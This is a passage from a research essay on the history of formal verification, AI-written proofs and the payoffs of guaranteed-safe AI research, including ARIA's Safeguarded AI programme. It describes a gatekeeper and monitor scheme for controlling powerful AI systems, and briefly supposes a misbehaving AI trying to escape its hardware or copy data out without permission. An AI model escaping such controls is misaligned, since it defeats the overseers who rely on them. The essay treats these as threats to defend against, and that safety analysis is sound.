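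A proof's length used to be a fair measure of the effort behind it, since experts wrote every line. Length now mostly affects how much computing power is needed to write and check the proof. The xv6 proof took a little over half a person-year if both researchers worked on it full time, compared with twenty person-years for seL4. This comparison overstates AI's contribution, because seL4's security guarantees are stronger and the xv6 team could build on two more decades of research, including a well-developed separation logic and a ready-made description of RISC-V.

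Models also build on earlier human work. Claude wrote the four-day Rocq proof described above by adapting a closely related proof by human experts, as Paraskevopoulou explains in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*.

Even with these reservations, proofs now take much less labour, including when the program changes. In the Anthropic project, whenever Claude changed the code, a tool generated a new theorem and Claude wrote a new proof.

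### What people still have to supply

Tolmach and Klaus agree with Lim and colleagues that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. AI can help with this too, as the broader harnesses show, but people still have to judge whether a specification expresses what they want. Lim's team left out two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each because nobody could properly review a harness that covered them.

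*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes one way to make such review easier. Hickey, a formal-methods specialist, spent five weeks directing AI agents that produced a verified compiler, other software and a processor design. With each theorem, the agents supplied a simpler statement and a proof that the theorem implies it. Someone who reads only the simpler statement may miss part of what the agents proved, but can't think they proved more than they did. The reader still has to know whether the statement describes what the system should do. Also, not all of the processor design was verified to the same standard. In the first version submitted for manufacture, only 32 per cent of the circuits that store data came from designs that Lean had checked.

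The environment a program runs in also needs a specification. CompCert's description of PowerPC omitted a 16-bit limit, and the official description of RISC-V contained an error even though specialists maintain it. AI agents can find such errors, as they did while verifying xv6, but only if a proof depends on the faulty part or someone compares the description with a real machine.

### How far the ambition is still unmet

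As of December 2026, engineers still do not routinely prove that ordinary programs do everything they should, which was the original ambition of formal methods. Most programs lack the specification such a proof would need. The largest set of AI-written proofs mainly shows that programs do not crash when used in particular ways.

Formal methods' ambitions are still unmet, but proofs are no longer limited to a few small programs, and not every proof takes experts years. Proving the absence of crashes is becoming practical for existing libraries, and xv6 is a complete system that nobody designed for verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as lower-risk targets for AI-assisted verification, but warns that even these will take considerable resources. In 2010, Microsoft's verification team failed to verify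 Hyper-V, which was about half that size.

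## How long the byproducts took to reach practice

Most of the byproducts took decades to become everyday tools, though choosing different start or end dates can halve the estimate.

### Seven ideas and their lags

An idea's first publication is fairly easy to date, but dating its routine use in industry takes judgement. The dates of use below are roughly when at least one organisation began to rely on the idea for real work.

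| Idea | First publication | First industrial use | Routine use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | 1977 | By 1987, in an Ada compiler | 2003, Astrée at Airbus | 26 |
| Model checking | 1981 | About 1995, at Intel | About 2001, at Intel | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | 1976 | 2008, SAGE at Microsoft | 2009, testing of Windows 7 | 33 |
| Separation logic | About 2001 | 2013, Facebook buys Monoidics | About 2014, Infer in code review | 13 |
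| Linear logic | 1987 | 2015, Rust 1.0 | About 2024, Rust overtakes C++ in new Android code | 37 |
| Security kernel | 1972 | 1985, SCOMP | Not yet, with fully proved code | 37 to seL4's proof in 2009 |
| Lean | 2013 | 2024, AlphaProof | 2026, AI research mathematics | 13 |

The median lag is 26 years. Measured only to first industrial use, it falls to 13.

The choice matters especially for abstract interpretation. Counting to the founding of PolySpace in 1999 gives 22 years, while counting to the Ada compiler gives at most ten. The 2001 date for model checking comes from Intel's 2021 statement that formal verification of execution clusters had been standard for two decades. Intel's main technique by then was symbolic simulation, so a stricter count might end at the Pentium Pro, which gives about 14 years. The figure for symbolic execution hardly changes, since Boyer's group published only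 a year before King.

The lag for the other byproducts depends just as much on the starting date. Infer depended on bi-abduction, which dates from 2009, about five years before Facebook's programmers were seeing Infer's reports. Rust's developers took memory regions from Cyclone, which had them in 2002, 13 years before Rust 1.0. The security kernel took 13 years if a proof of the design is enough, as it was for SCOMP, and 37 if the proof must cover the code. Lean is a tool rather than an idea, but counting from Milner's first LCF in 1972 gives a lag of 54 years.

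### Other software was slow too

*Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) followed technologies of the 1960s and 1970s, including Unix, structured programming and formal verification, through six phases from basic research to popularisation. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, quotes its main result, that a technology took 15 to 20 years to mature enough to spread through the profession. The mean was 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23. A technology took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available once it had been developed.

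According to *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019), formal verification had reached only the fifth phase of maturation by 1985, 18 years after Floyd's paper. In that phase, people outside the original group try a technology out.

The Impact Project, which Osterweil, Ghezzi and colleagues set up to study how research affects software practice, found much the same. Its study of middleware, the software that lets programs on different computers work together, put the gap between first publication and widespread availability in products at 15 to 20 years. *Impact of Research on Middleware Technology*, by Emmerich, Aoyama and Sventek, gives the example of remote procedure calls, which let a program run a function on another machine. The key ideas date from the mid-1970s, Sun and Apollo built them into their operating systems in the late 1980s, and standards followed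 in the early 1990s.

Some ideas reached practice much faster. Wolf's *Does Software Engineering Research have Impact on Software Engineering Practice?* dates research on change sets, which group related edits to a program, to 1980 at Xerox, and a commercial product that used them to 1983. Programmers also made serious use of research tools such as Make, which rebuilds a program after a change.

Redwine and Riddle counted the years until a technology was ready to spread, and Emmerich and colleagues counted until it was widely available in products. Both points fall between first industrial use and routine use, so the comparable figure for formal methods is between 13 and 26 years. That range includes 15 to 20 years, so formal methods were not clearly slower than other software. Symbolic execution was an exception, because even its first industrial use came 32 years after King's paper. Linear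 logic was another, unless the years are counted from Cyclone.

### Ideas that never arrived

Most of this evidence comes from successes. Wolf explains that the Impact Project's teams start from a widespread practice and trace it backwards. The "tire tracks" diagram, the best-known chart of research and industry, has the same limitation. It links research to new industries with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to the National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012). The National Academies' *Key Lessons About the Nature of Research in Information Technology* says that the time from first concept to successful market is often decades and that even projects that appear to have failed often contribute to later technology. That may be right, but a chart that starts from successful industries can't show how often apparently failed projects contribute.

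The seven ideas in the table have the same bias, and it could be large. Six of them reached routine use, the slowest after 37 years. If, for each of those six, there was another promising idea that never did, half of the twelve would have no lag to measure, and the median lag would be at least 37 years.

The bias also makes recent ideas look quick. An idea from 2013 can have reached practice by 2026 only if it took 13 years or less, and slower ideas of the same age may reach practice later or never. So although separation logic and Lean have the shortest lags, ideas may not be reaching industry any faster than before.

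A lag also does not show how long a tool stayed in use. Microsoft relied on the Static Driver Verifier for Windows 7 and later dropped it.

### What the delays were for

Some ideas could not work well until researchers solved another problem. Symbolic execution needed fast solvers such as Chaff, and separation logic needed bi-abduction. Computers also became much faster over these decades, and SAGE looked for bugs on 200 machines, which would have been too expensive to justify in 1976. It is therefore hard to say how much of the credit belongs to better algorithms.

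In other cases the method existed but had few buyers. Model checking was 13 years old when the Pentium bug came to light, and abstract interpretation was 19 when Ariane 5 broke up. Intel then concentrated on verifying arithmetic, and PolySpace opened three years after the Ariane accident. Each failure gave a company or an agency a reason to pay for an existing theory. Makers of security kernels never found enough customers with such a reason.

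Researchers sometimes had to change their aims before anyone would use the results. Infer's developers gave up strict soundness, and Rust's designers allowed `unsafe` blocks. Lean's delay was the most unusual, because the AI systems that now use it heavily did not exist when de Moura began developing it.

Redwine and Riddle's cases fit this mixture of causes. As Locklear summarises them, high costs and practitioners' reluctance to change their habits slowed adoption, while a recognised and urgent need made it almost immediate. In work for the Impact Project, Emmerich and colleagues found that almost every middleware technology they traced led back to a doctoral thesis, and that the most successful form of transfer was people changing jobs. Likewise, a former student of Cousot's co-founded PolySpace, and several researchers behind separation logic joined Facebook with their company.

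More research money could have shortened the wait for a solver but would have done much less to create customers. Redwine and Riddle warned that predicting one technology's timetable from those of others would be difficult, if not impossible.

### Was there a formal methods winter?

One explanation for the long lags is that industry lost interest. On this view, Hoare's 1996 admission that software had become reliable without proof marked the start of a "formal methods winter", like the AI winters in which funding and enthusiasm collapsed.

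Hillel Wayne rejects this in *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (Computer Things, 2021). He argues that industry interest could not have declined because industry had never been interested in formal methods. Academic research continued at about the same pace after 1996, and important tools appeared soon afterwards.

Wayne's own explanation is cost. Companies weigh proof against tests, code reviews and safer languages, all of which are improving too. Formal methods could bring a program closer to perfection, but few companies needed that. The driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro needed that level of correctness, and its verified software took six years, 115,000 lines in a specification language called B, and two purpose-built compilers.

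Wayne is probably right that there was no general collapse, but "never interested" is too strong. Honeywell and Digital both spent money on verified security and then retreated, and by 1996 Intel and AMD were verifying arithmetic. It looks more like separate markets opened and closed at different times. A single winter also fits badly with the table, where the delays end in different decades and for different reasons.

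Wayne thought Z3 was the field's nearest thing to a breakthrough, and that even its effect was gradual, since it came from making other tools easier to build. In 2021, when proofs still required scarce experts, he predicted that formal methods would keep growing but never become widespread. AI has since reduced the work of writing proofs far more abruptly than Z3 did, so his prediction now depends on the effort that formal methods still require.

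### How much of the lag AI can remove

Building a tool and persuading organisations to use it take time for different reasons. Astrée's developers took only two years to go from starting work on the analyser to a proof about the A340's software. If AI had reduced those two years to nothing, abstract interpretation would still have taken 24 years to reach practice. For separation logic, however, about eight of the 13 years passed before anyone published bi-abduction. AI that does research could greatly shorten that kind of delay.

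AI has already shortened the building stage. The xv6 proof took 102 days, including the framework. Claude's verified kernel for Lean, a response to the bug of July 2026, was used to check the Riemann proof in November, about four months later. However, the kernel used old ideas, and its users already had Lean, knew about the bug and badly wanted a second opinion. Their situation resembles the urgent need that Redwine and Riddle associated with almost immediate adoption.

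Most organisations are harder to change. AI can write a specification for an engineer who never learned TLA+, and it can fit a tool into an existing codebase. It has less control over regulators, procurement and the replacement of old equipment. The aviation standard that gave manufacturers formal credit for analyses like Astrée's appeared eight years after the A340 result, and CHERI needs new processors. Even among chip engineers, most of whom now use AI, few have integrated it broadly into verification.

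Going by Redwine and Riddle's averages, if AI removed all the time before a technology was developed but adoption stayed as slow as in the 1970s, roughly 7.5 of the 17 years would remain. Adoption is probably faster now because companies can distribute software over the internet, but nobody seems to have measured how long organisations take to adopt AI-built verification tools.

Even a lag of a few years is long compared with the pace of AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that trend held, a verification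 tool that took two years to spread would reach practice when models' horizons were about a hundred times longer than when the tool was finished.

The doubling time looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be off by a factor of two or more. The meaning of a longer horizon is less clear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

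AI may also be changing real work more slowly than the benchmark suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. If that gap persists, organisations will have more time to adopt new safeguards than METR's trend suggests, but AI will also be less help in building and installing them.

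METR's results suggest that writing proofs will speed up most, because models did best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what a verification tool should prove, and whether its guarantee is worth relying on, is closer to a judgement task.

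## Whether the byproducts needed the grand ambition

A tool that took decades to appear can still support the argument from precedent, but only if the attempt to prove programs correct helped produce it.

To judge whether a tool needed the grand ambition, we can ask whether it would have appeared within about five years of its actual date, and been as good, if nobody had tried to prove whole programs correct from the 1960s on. In this counterfactual, logic, compilers and chip design would still have existed, and the same researchers would have worked on something else.

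We can't directly test whether a byproduct needed the grand ambition, but designers often recorded which problem led them to an idea. If people with no interest in proof built something similar at about the same time, the idea probably did not depend on the ambition.

### The case for a hard target

A bug finder can skip whatever it handles badly. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* explains that Coverity's tool could ignore assembly code, functions or entire files that caused trouble. A verifier that skips a file has not proved the whole program correct, so people who wanted full proofs had to solve problems that others could avoid. Pointers are the best example. They were a problem for Hoare's method from the start, and researchers took about thirty years to arrive at separation logic. A project that had to pay for itself within a few years would have worked around pointers instead.

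In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) argues that industry should solve the easiest parts of the most common problems, while pure research should pursue ideals such as correctness far beyond anyone's current needs. He had planned his own career that way. In 1968 he left the computer industry for a university because he expected his method to occupy his whole working life and to reach industry only after he retired. He retired in 1999 and judged that both expectations had come true.

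Hoare had also expected standard logic to be enough for proofs about programs. Instead, he wrote, researchers invented new logics for the purpose, including temporal, linear and separation logic. Of those three, only separation logic was clearly invented for proofs about programs. Philosophers had developed temporal logic before Pnueli applied it to programs, and Girard's linear logic was about proofs in general.

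The claim that the ambition produced fast solvers is also only partly right. Hoare estimated that algorithms for finding proofs and counterexamples had become at least a thousand times more efficient since 1969. But the solvers GRASP and Chaff came from chip design, where there were separate reasons to fund them. The programming language ML is better evidence that the ambition mattered, since Milner's group designed its main features for a theorem prover.

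### Tools that began elsewhere

Steve Johnson of Bell Labs wrote lint, an early checker for C programs, while building a portable compiler. Johnson (2017) recalls in *What sparked lint?* that C compilers of the mid-1970s did not check that calls to a function matched its definition. A programmer who changed a function but missed one of its calls usually got a crash. Johnson needed a way to test the part of his compiler that reads source code, so he had it print a line for every function call and definition, sorted the lines, and wrote a small program to report mismatches. This also exposed bugs in the compiler.

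When Bell Labs moved Unix to a new computer, the Interdata 8/32, Johnson extended Lint to warn about code that would not work on other machines. He names one forerunner, Barbara Ryder's PFORT, which flagged Fortran code that some of the six major compilers would not handle.

*Lint, a C Program Checker* (Johnson, 1978), the tool's manual, does cite theory, but as a reason to aim lower. Whether a program ever reaches a given call can depend on its input, and no general method can decide such questions. Lint therefore assumed that a program might call any function it mentioned.

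Coverity came from operating-systems research. According to *A couple billion lines of code later*, by Chou, Chelf and colleagues, co-founder Dawson Engler had written a doctoral thesis on a new operating system before he started work on bug finding at Stanford in 1999. The team's "central religion was results", and it avoided specifications wherever it could. By December 2009, about 700 customers had licensed Coverity's product.

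Coverity's standard checks included whether a program releases every lock it acquires. Microsoft's SLAM project, which came from verification research, began checking the same kind of rule at about the same time. Engineers would still have found many missing releases without SLAM, but SLAM could also prove that a driver obeyed the rule, given its model of Windows, which Coverity could not do. Engler's group also drew on formal methods in its later work on model checking and automatic test generation, and KLEE was one result.

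Fuzzing started one evening when a researcher at the University of Wisconsin was using a work computer over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line kept adding stray characters to the commands, and several Unix programs crashed. Miller, Fredriksen and So then fed random characters to 88 utilities on several versions of Unix, as they report in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). On each version they tested fully, between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung. They had considered formal verification but judged it "too onerous" for a complete set of utilities.

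Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, had already done something similar. In a message quoted by McVoy (2022), Ritchie's colleague Douglas McIlroy recalls a demonstration in which Ritchie gave a line of 2,000 characters to every program in a standard Unix directory. Many programs crashed, but the crashes didn't prompt anyone to fix them.

Types in programming languages have roots in both practical programming and logic. *Several types of types in programming languages* (2015) finds no sign that the logicians' term "type" influenced the designers of Algol, who used types to separate integers, real numbers and true/false values. The logician Haskell Curry had proved an early version of type soundness for a mathematical theory of programs, but his proof had no known effect on later languages. Logic had much more influence afterwards. *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* (2018) quotes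 Robert Harper, who helped design Standard ML, crediting ideas from logic with revolutionising the study of programming languages in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Hoare and Parnas on what proof contributed

Hoare himself supplied some of the best evidence that software could be reliable without proof. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) told a formal methods conference that the problem of program correctness had turned out "far less serious than predicted". He cited MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, of which software errors explained only about ten.

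Hoare credited design reviews, testing, the steady removal of errors from products in use, and over-engineering with making software reliable. Telephone exchanges, for example, ran programs that checked the system's tables and reset suspicious entries to safe values. Such checks could lengthen the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare also suggested that fixing bugs one at a time works so well because people use a program in much the same ways every day, so the bugs that matter show up early and most of the rest may never cause trouble.

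That reasoning fails when someone is deliberately looking for the rare bugs. By 2009 Hoare thought that hackers' attacks, which no one had predicted, had finally interested the software industry in verification. He thought accidents had not, and that managers had responded to the loss of Ariane 5 with more testing. He was too sweeping about Ariane, since the accident also led to PolySpace.

The 1996 paper also argues that theory had shaped ordinary practice more than programmers realised. IBM's hesitant managers agreed to ban jumps, instructions that send a program to an arbitrary point in its text, only after a theorem by Böhm and Jacopini showed that programmers could always manage without them. Hoare's other "triumphs" of theory are type checking and information hiding, which keeps the inner workings of one part of a program out of reach of the others.

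These examples are better evidence for the value of theory than for the value of the ambition to prove whole programs correct. Böhm and Jacopini's theorem concerns what programs without jumps can do, not whether any particular program is right. The history of Algol's types partly contradicts Hoare's account. The origin of information hiding is also open to dispute. Hoare traces it to Algol 60 and predicate logic, while *Splitting the Difference* (Shapiro, 1997) traces the name to work David Parnas published in 1972 to limit how much a programmer had to keep in mind.

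Parnas later became a prominent critic of formal methods, though he had used mathematical specifications himself. In *Really Rethinking 'Formal Methods'* (2010), he called on researchers to question their assumptions and find out why industry had not widely adopted their methods. In *The use of mathematics in software development* (2011), he wrote that the drastic improvement in software they had predicted "has never materialized".

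The lecture slides *Formal Methods* summarise two of his arguments from 2010. The first is that if industry used these methods routinely, researchers would not still be publishing papers about individual successes. The second is that many of those successes happened simply because clever people looked hard at the code.

Close reading explains some successes, such as the bugs Gonthier found in the Wildfire challenge without mechanical help, but not the DynamoDB bug, which only a model checker found. The argument about publications did not hold for chips, because Intel was already replacing tests with proof, but it was mostly right about software. As late as May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* described verification as protecting a narrow set of critical components while the software around them shipped unverified.

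### Did the ambition cause delay?

A third view is that the ambition did harm, because the useful results came only when researchers aimed lower. Shapiro argues that the wish for one dramatic solution "hindered rather than helped" people working on software, and that exaggerated claims provoked an equally strong reaction. Hoare came to agree in part, and said in 2009 that his "basic mistake" had been to set proof in opposition to testing. He had been surprised that Microsoft's programmers used assertions to catch errors during overnight tests, long before anyone could use them to prove the programs correct.

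Researchers' attitudes may also have discouraged simpler tools. Coverity's developers recall that unsound tools were still controversial in the research community around 2000. Jackson and Wing had been urging partial methods for only a few years by then. If such attitudes kept people from building bug finders in the 1980s, programmers may have gone without better tools for a decade or more.

But researchers had proposed modest aims early on. King's symbolic execution, from 1976, still had to wait for fast solvers. Ritchie's demonstration needed neither a theory nor a solver, but there was no demand for it, and his colleagues didn't fix the bugs. People who wanted full proofs weren't to blame for either delay.

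Lowering the aim also worked best when developers already had an ambitious theory to relax. Infer's developers gave up strict soundness only after they had a sound theory of how procedures use memory. Criticism of formal methods helped too. AdaCore's *Did SPARK 2014 Rethink Formal Methods?* (2016) says that Parnas's article, which listed 17 areas that needed rethinking, influenced the design of SPARK 2014, a language meant for verification. The grand ambition probably delayed some simple bug finders, but it is hard to blame for the longest lags.

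### Grading the tools

In the table below, a direct descendant is a tool whose central idea came from people trying to prove programs correct. A mixed case has essential parts from both inside and outside that effort. An independent invention began elsewhere, even if its builders later borrowed from formal methods. The last column gives the closest alternative to each tool, because even a direct descendant may have been replaceable.

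| Tool or idea | Grade | Evidence | Closest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | Direct | Turing, Floyd and Hoare used them in proofs | Run-time array checks in Hoare's Algol compiler |
| ML | Direct | Milner's group designed its main features for LCF | HOPE, from another Edinburgh group |
| Abstract interpretation | Direct | Radhia Cousot wanted to calculate invariants that others invented by hand | Compiler analyses, which could not handle intervals |
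| Model checking | Direct | Clarke came to it from Hoare's logic | None clear |
| Symbolic execution | Direct | King had built a program verifier | Fuzzing, for finding bugs |
| Separation logic and Infer | Direct | The logic extends Hoare's to pointers | Coverity, for finding bugs |
| TLA+ | Direct | Lamport extended Floyd and Hoare's reasoning to concurrent systems | Simulation and stress tests, for finding bugs |
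| Proof assistants | Mixed | LCF began with programs, Automath with mathematics | Automath |
| Everyday type systems | Mixed | Fortran and Algol had types early; ML spread type inference | Fortran's and Algol's own types |
| Solvers | Mixed | Nelson and Oppen built a verifier; GRASP and Chaff came from chip design | GRASP and Chaff |
| CHERI's capabilities | Mixed | PSOS used capabilities, but so did earlier machines | The earlier machines |
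| lint | Independent | Johnson was testing a compiler and moving Unix | – |
| Coverity | Independent | Engler came from operating systems | – |
| Fuzzing | Independent | Line noise crashed Unix programs | – |

The tools were not chosen at random, so the number with each grade means little. The alternatives to each tool are more informative. People outside the proof effort usually had other ways to find bugs, but they had much less to offer an engineer who needed to know that no bug of a certain kind remained. Lint, Coverity and fuzzers could not have proved to Airbus that the A340's flight-control software had no run-time errors. Type checkers are the main exception, because Algol already had a simple form of them.

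The claim that the ambition was needed is therefore strongest for tools that give guarantees and weakest for bug finders. ML, which HOPE might have replaced, falls in between.

### What else the money could have bought

Even a byproduct that needed the ambition may not have justified the people and money spent on formal methods. The fair comparison is with the best other use of those resources, such as code inspection, better testing or safer languages. Nobody seems to have worked out what formal methods cost in total.

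Fuzzing shows that an alternative could be cheap. It began as a project for a graduate course in 1988, and the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and Digital supported the research. Digital was also paying for its VAX security kernel at the time, so the same company could sponsor both proof and random testing. Judging by Ritchie's demonstration, a few people could have started serious fuzzing years earlier. They needed someone to take crashes on strange input seriously more than they needed a larger budget.

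It is also unclear whether the researchers would have moved to more practical work without program proving. Hoare left industry because he wanted a problem that would last a career. Some people like him might have built testing tools, but others might have gone into pure mathematics.

Most of the ideas directly connected to program proving came from small groups. Hoare wrote his 1969 paper alone, the Cousots worked as a pair, and Clarke developed model checking with one student. Sponsors also funded much larger projects to build and certify secure systems, and Lipner judged that the Orange Book's costs outweighed its benefits. A cheaper programme might therefore have produced most of the same ideas. Work on provers would have gone more slowly without the security projects, but the byproducts were not worth everything that sponsors spent.

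### Hilbert's programme and the trouble with good examples

Defenders of ambitious failures can cite a more famous case. In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted to base all of mathematics on axioms and to prove, by elementary reasoning, that they never lead to a contradiction. He also wanted a mechanical procedure for deciding whether any given logical statement is valid. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of the kind Hilbert needed could prove every truth of arithmetic, or its own consistency. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no such decision procedure could exist.

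Turing had to define what a procedure is before he could prove that no procedure would work. He did so by describing an imaginary machine, thirteen years before his own proof of a program, and that machine became a foundation of computability theory. Johnson compromised in lint because of the undecidable "halting problem", which comes from the same theory. An earlier grand ambition therefore contributed something even to lint, which took almost nothing from program proving.

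Hilbert's programme does better on the counterfactual test than most of formal methods, because answering his question about a decision procedure required a theory of procedures. It also failed for a different reason. Theorems ruled out Hilbert's main aims, whereas program proving fell short mostly because it took too much work.

Neither case is much evidence of how ambitious failures usually turn out. Hoare made a similar comparison in 1996, when he wrote that President Nixon's campaign to cure cancer within ten years had failed totally but had contributed to molecular medicine. People remember such programmes because they produced something valuable. If five failed programmes had each produced something as valuable as computability theory, a writer looking for precedents would name the same five whether ten programmes had failed or a thousand. But the share of failures that produced something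 this valuable would be a half if ten had failed and one in two hundred if a thousand had.

Estimating that rate would require a list of programmes chosen for their ambition before anyone knew the results. The five secure systems of the 1970s and 1980s come a little closer to such a list, because people remember them mainly for what they attempted. PSOS and SCOMP had clear successors, while the UCLA kernel, KSOS and the VAX kernel did not. But five projects from one country, mostly intended for the same military customer, are far too few to give a general rate.

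## What the record suggests for guaranteed-safe AI research

ARIA published the aims of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024, before the outcome was known. Dalrymple, first author of the position paper on guaranteed-safe AI, designed the programme. By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled one of the programme's three parts and redirected another.

### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple did not want powerful AI systems to act on the world directly. Whatever they proposed would first have to pass a gatekeeper, a trusted program that checks proofs. For an electricity grid, the plan would work roughly like this:

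1. People, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen to it.
2. A powerful AI system proposes a way of running the grid, with a proof that the proposal meets the specification in the model.
3. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the proposal if the proof fails.
4. Once a proposal is in use, a monitor compares the real grid with the model. If they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over.

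The gatekeeper has the same role as the kernel in Milner's LCF. But LCF's kernel needs only the rules of logic, while the gatekeeper also needs an accurate model of the grid.

ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote a new thesis for the programme in May 2026. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the demonstrations also had a political aim. If AI could earn money in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

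### ARIA changes course

In November 2025, shortly before applications were due, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so many of the skills ARIA wanted to fund would probably "come online soon by default". Dalrymple also said that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the proof tools.

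ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in the physical world, such as energy and supply chains, but let existing projects finish. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a different reason for the decision. The demonstrations were meant to offer a safer alternative to the general chat interface, on the hypothesis that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. Offering grid operators a safer interface does not remove the danger if anyone can already reach such a model through a chat window.

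The May 2026 thesis made cybersecurity the first application and described timely international consensus on gatekeepers as "less likely" than before. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20 million for the cybersecurity work, including about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams that will build verified products. Other teams will attack those products. ARIA took this approach from HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, now runs the agency. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now cross the internet.

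### A fallback and a response to faster AI

ARIA seems to have cancelled the machine-learning work because AI progress had sped up. It still wanted AI systems that could write proofs, but expected others to build them. Within a year, general-purpose models had written proofs about 123 existing libraries and a small operating system, which supports that judgement.

ARIA gave up on early consensus about gatekeepers and turned to a fallback because it concluded that countries would not agree in time to require gatekeepers. Nobody had shown that a gatekeeper could not run a grid safely, so the decision is evidence about politics and timing, not about whether the design works.

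Faster AI progress alone does less to explain why the programme dropped its physical applications, since better AI should also make a grid easier to model. Dalrymple also argued that if AI will change society sooner, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and that information technology gives feedback much faster than physical industries do. All these reasons come from the funder, which would naturally prefer to present a change of plan as an opportunity. But the funder also volunteered that its route to international agreement had become less likely, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to look successful.

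Researchers in program proving took much longer than ARIA to lower their aims. Jackson and Wing published their case for partial methods 27 years after Hoare's paper, whereas ARIA changed course about a year and a half after its programme began. Dalrymple and colleagues had named several fallback uses in their 2024 paper, so ARIA did not have to discover them by accident. So far, ARIA has only moved money towards these uses. The benefit depends on whether the products withstand attack and whether anyone adopts them.

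ARIA has not scaled back every ambition. Ammann wants a single mathematical foundation for combining differential equations, random processes, computer programs and neural networks, and compares the hoped-for effect to that of the 1970 relational model, which most business databases still use. A company that needed a verified firewall next year would not pay for this. If separation logic is a guide, such a project may produce ideas that a more practical one would not need to invent.

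Max Tegmark, who had called proof the only path to controllable AGI, has moved in a similar direction. His slides, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), present certificates for conventional software, including a cryptographic library and a storage system.

### Three possible payoffs

The history of formal methods supports some payoffs of guaranteed-safe AI research much better than others:

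| Possible payoff | Closest precedents | Support from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Proof tools and verified conventional software | LCF, seL4, CompCert, HACMS | Strong |
| Guarantees for small neural networks and narrow controllers | Astrée, chip arithmetic | Some |
| Guarantees about a general AI's effects on the world | None close | Little |

The record strongly supports expecting proof tools and verified software from guaranteed-safe AI research, because formal methods have already produced both. They matter for AI safety because AI companies run their models on ordinary chips and software, which thieves could break into and a misbehaving AI system might try to escape.

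RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes special data centres for running trained models. Their designers would include as few features as possible and use formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. RAND's researchers say the centres could be built today with proven technology. Because the centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, the researchers recommend them for national security and emergency response, and also recommend pilot projects. Schell's security kernel followed the same principle of keeping the critical part small enough to analyse. Digital's version lost customers partly because it lacked Ethernet, and a data centre with few connections could lose customers outside government for a similar reason.

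Security specialists rate this work as useful but do not put it first. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in its ranking by importance. Such verification would aim to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying data out without permission. Systems for controlling what AI agents may do came third, and hardware that protects models while they run came fourth. The ranking measures how much each area would matter if it succeeded, not how likely it is to succeed. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company whose products fit the recommendation on verification.

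The bigger doubt is who will pay. Coverity found far more customers for its bug finder than Honeywell did for SCOMP. Much of the new work on security proofs depends on public or charitable money. For example, a RAND research centre conceived and is funding Galois' *High Voltage*. In that project, two companies are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel, the part of the WireGuard networking software that sets up a secure connection between two computers. Amazon pays for proofs about its own services, and an AI company has a similar reason to protect its models from theft. But the company would not bear most of the damage if a stolen model harmed other people.

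### From Reluplex to verified neural networks

A neural network has as exact a meaning as any other program, since it is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions. Ammann therefore regards representing one mathematically as more of a practical problem than a conceptual one. The difficulty is that training sets the network's parameters, the numbers it multiplies and adds, without giving each part a purpose that people can identify. A programmer can usually explain why a loop exists, which helps in finding its invariant, but nobody can explain why most of a network's parameters are there.

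Small networks can still be analysed. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a very small network with one input, x, and one output, y:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
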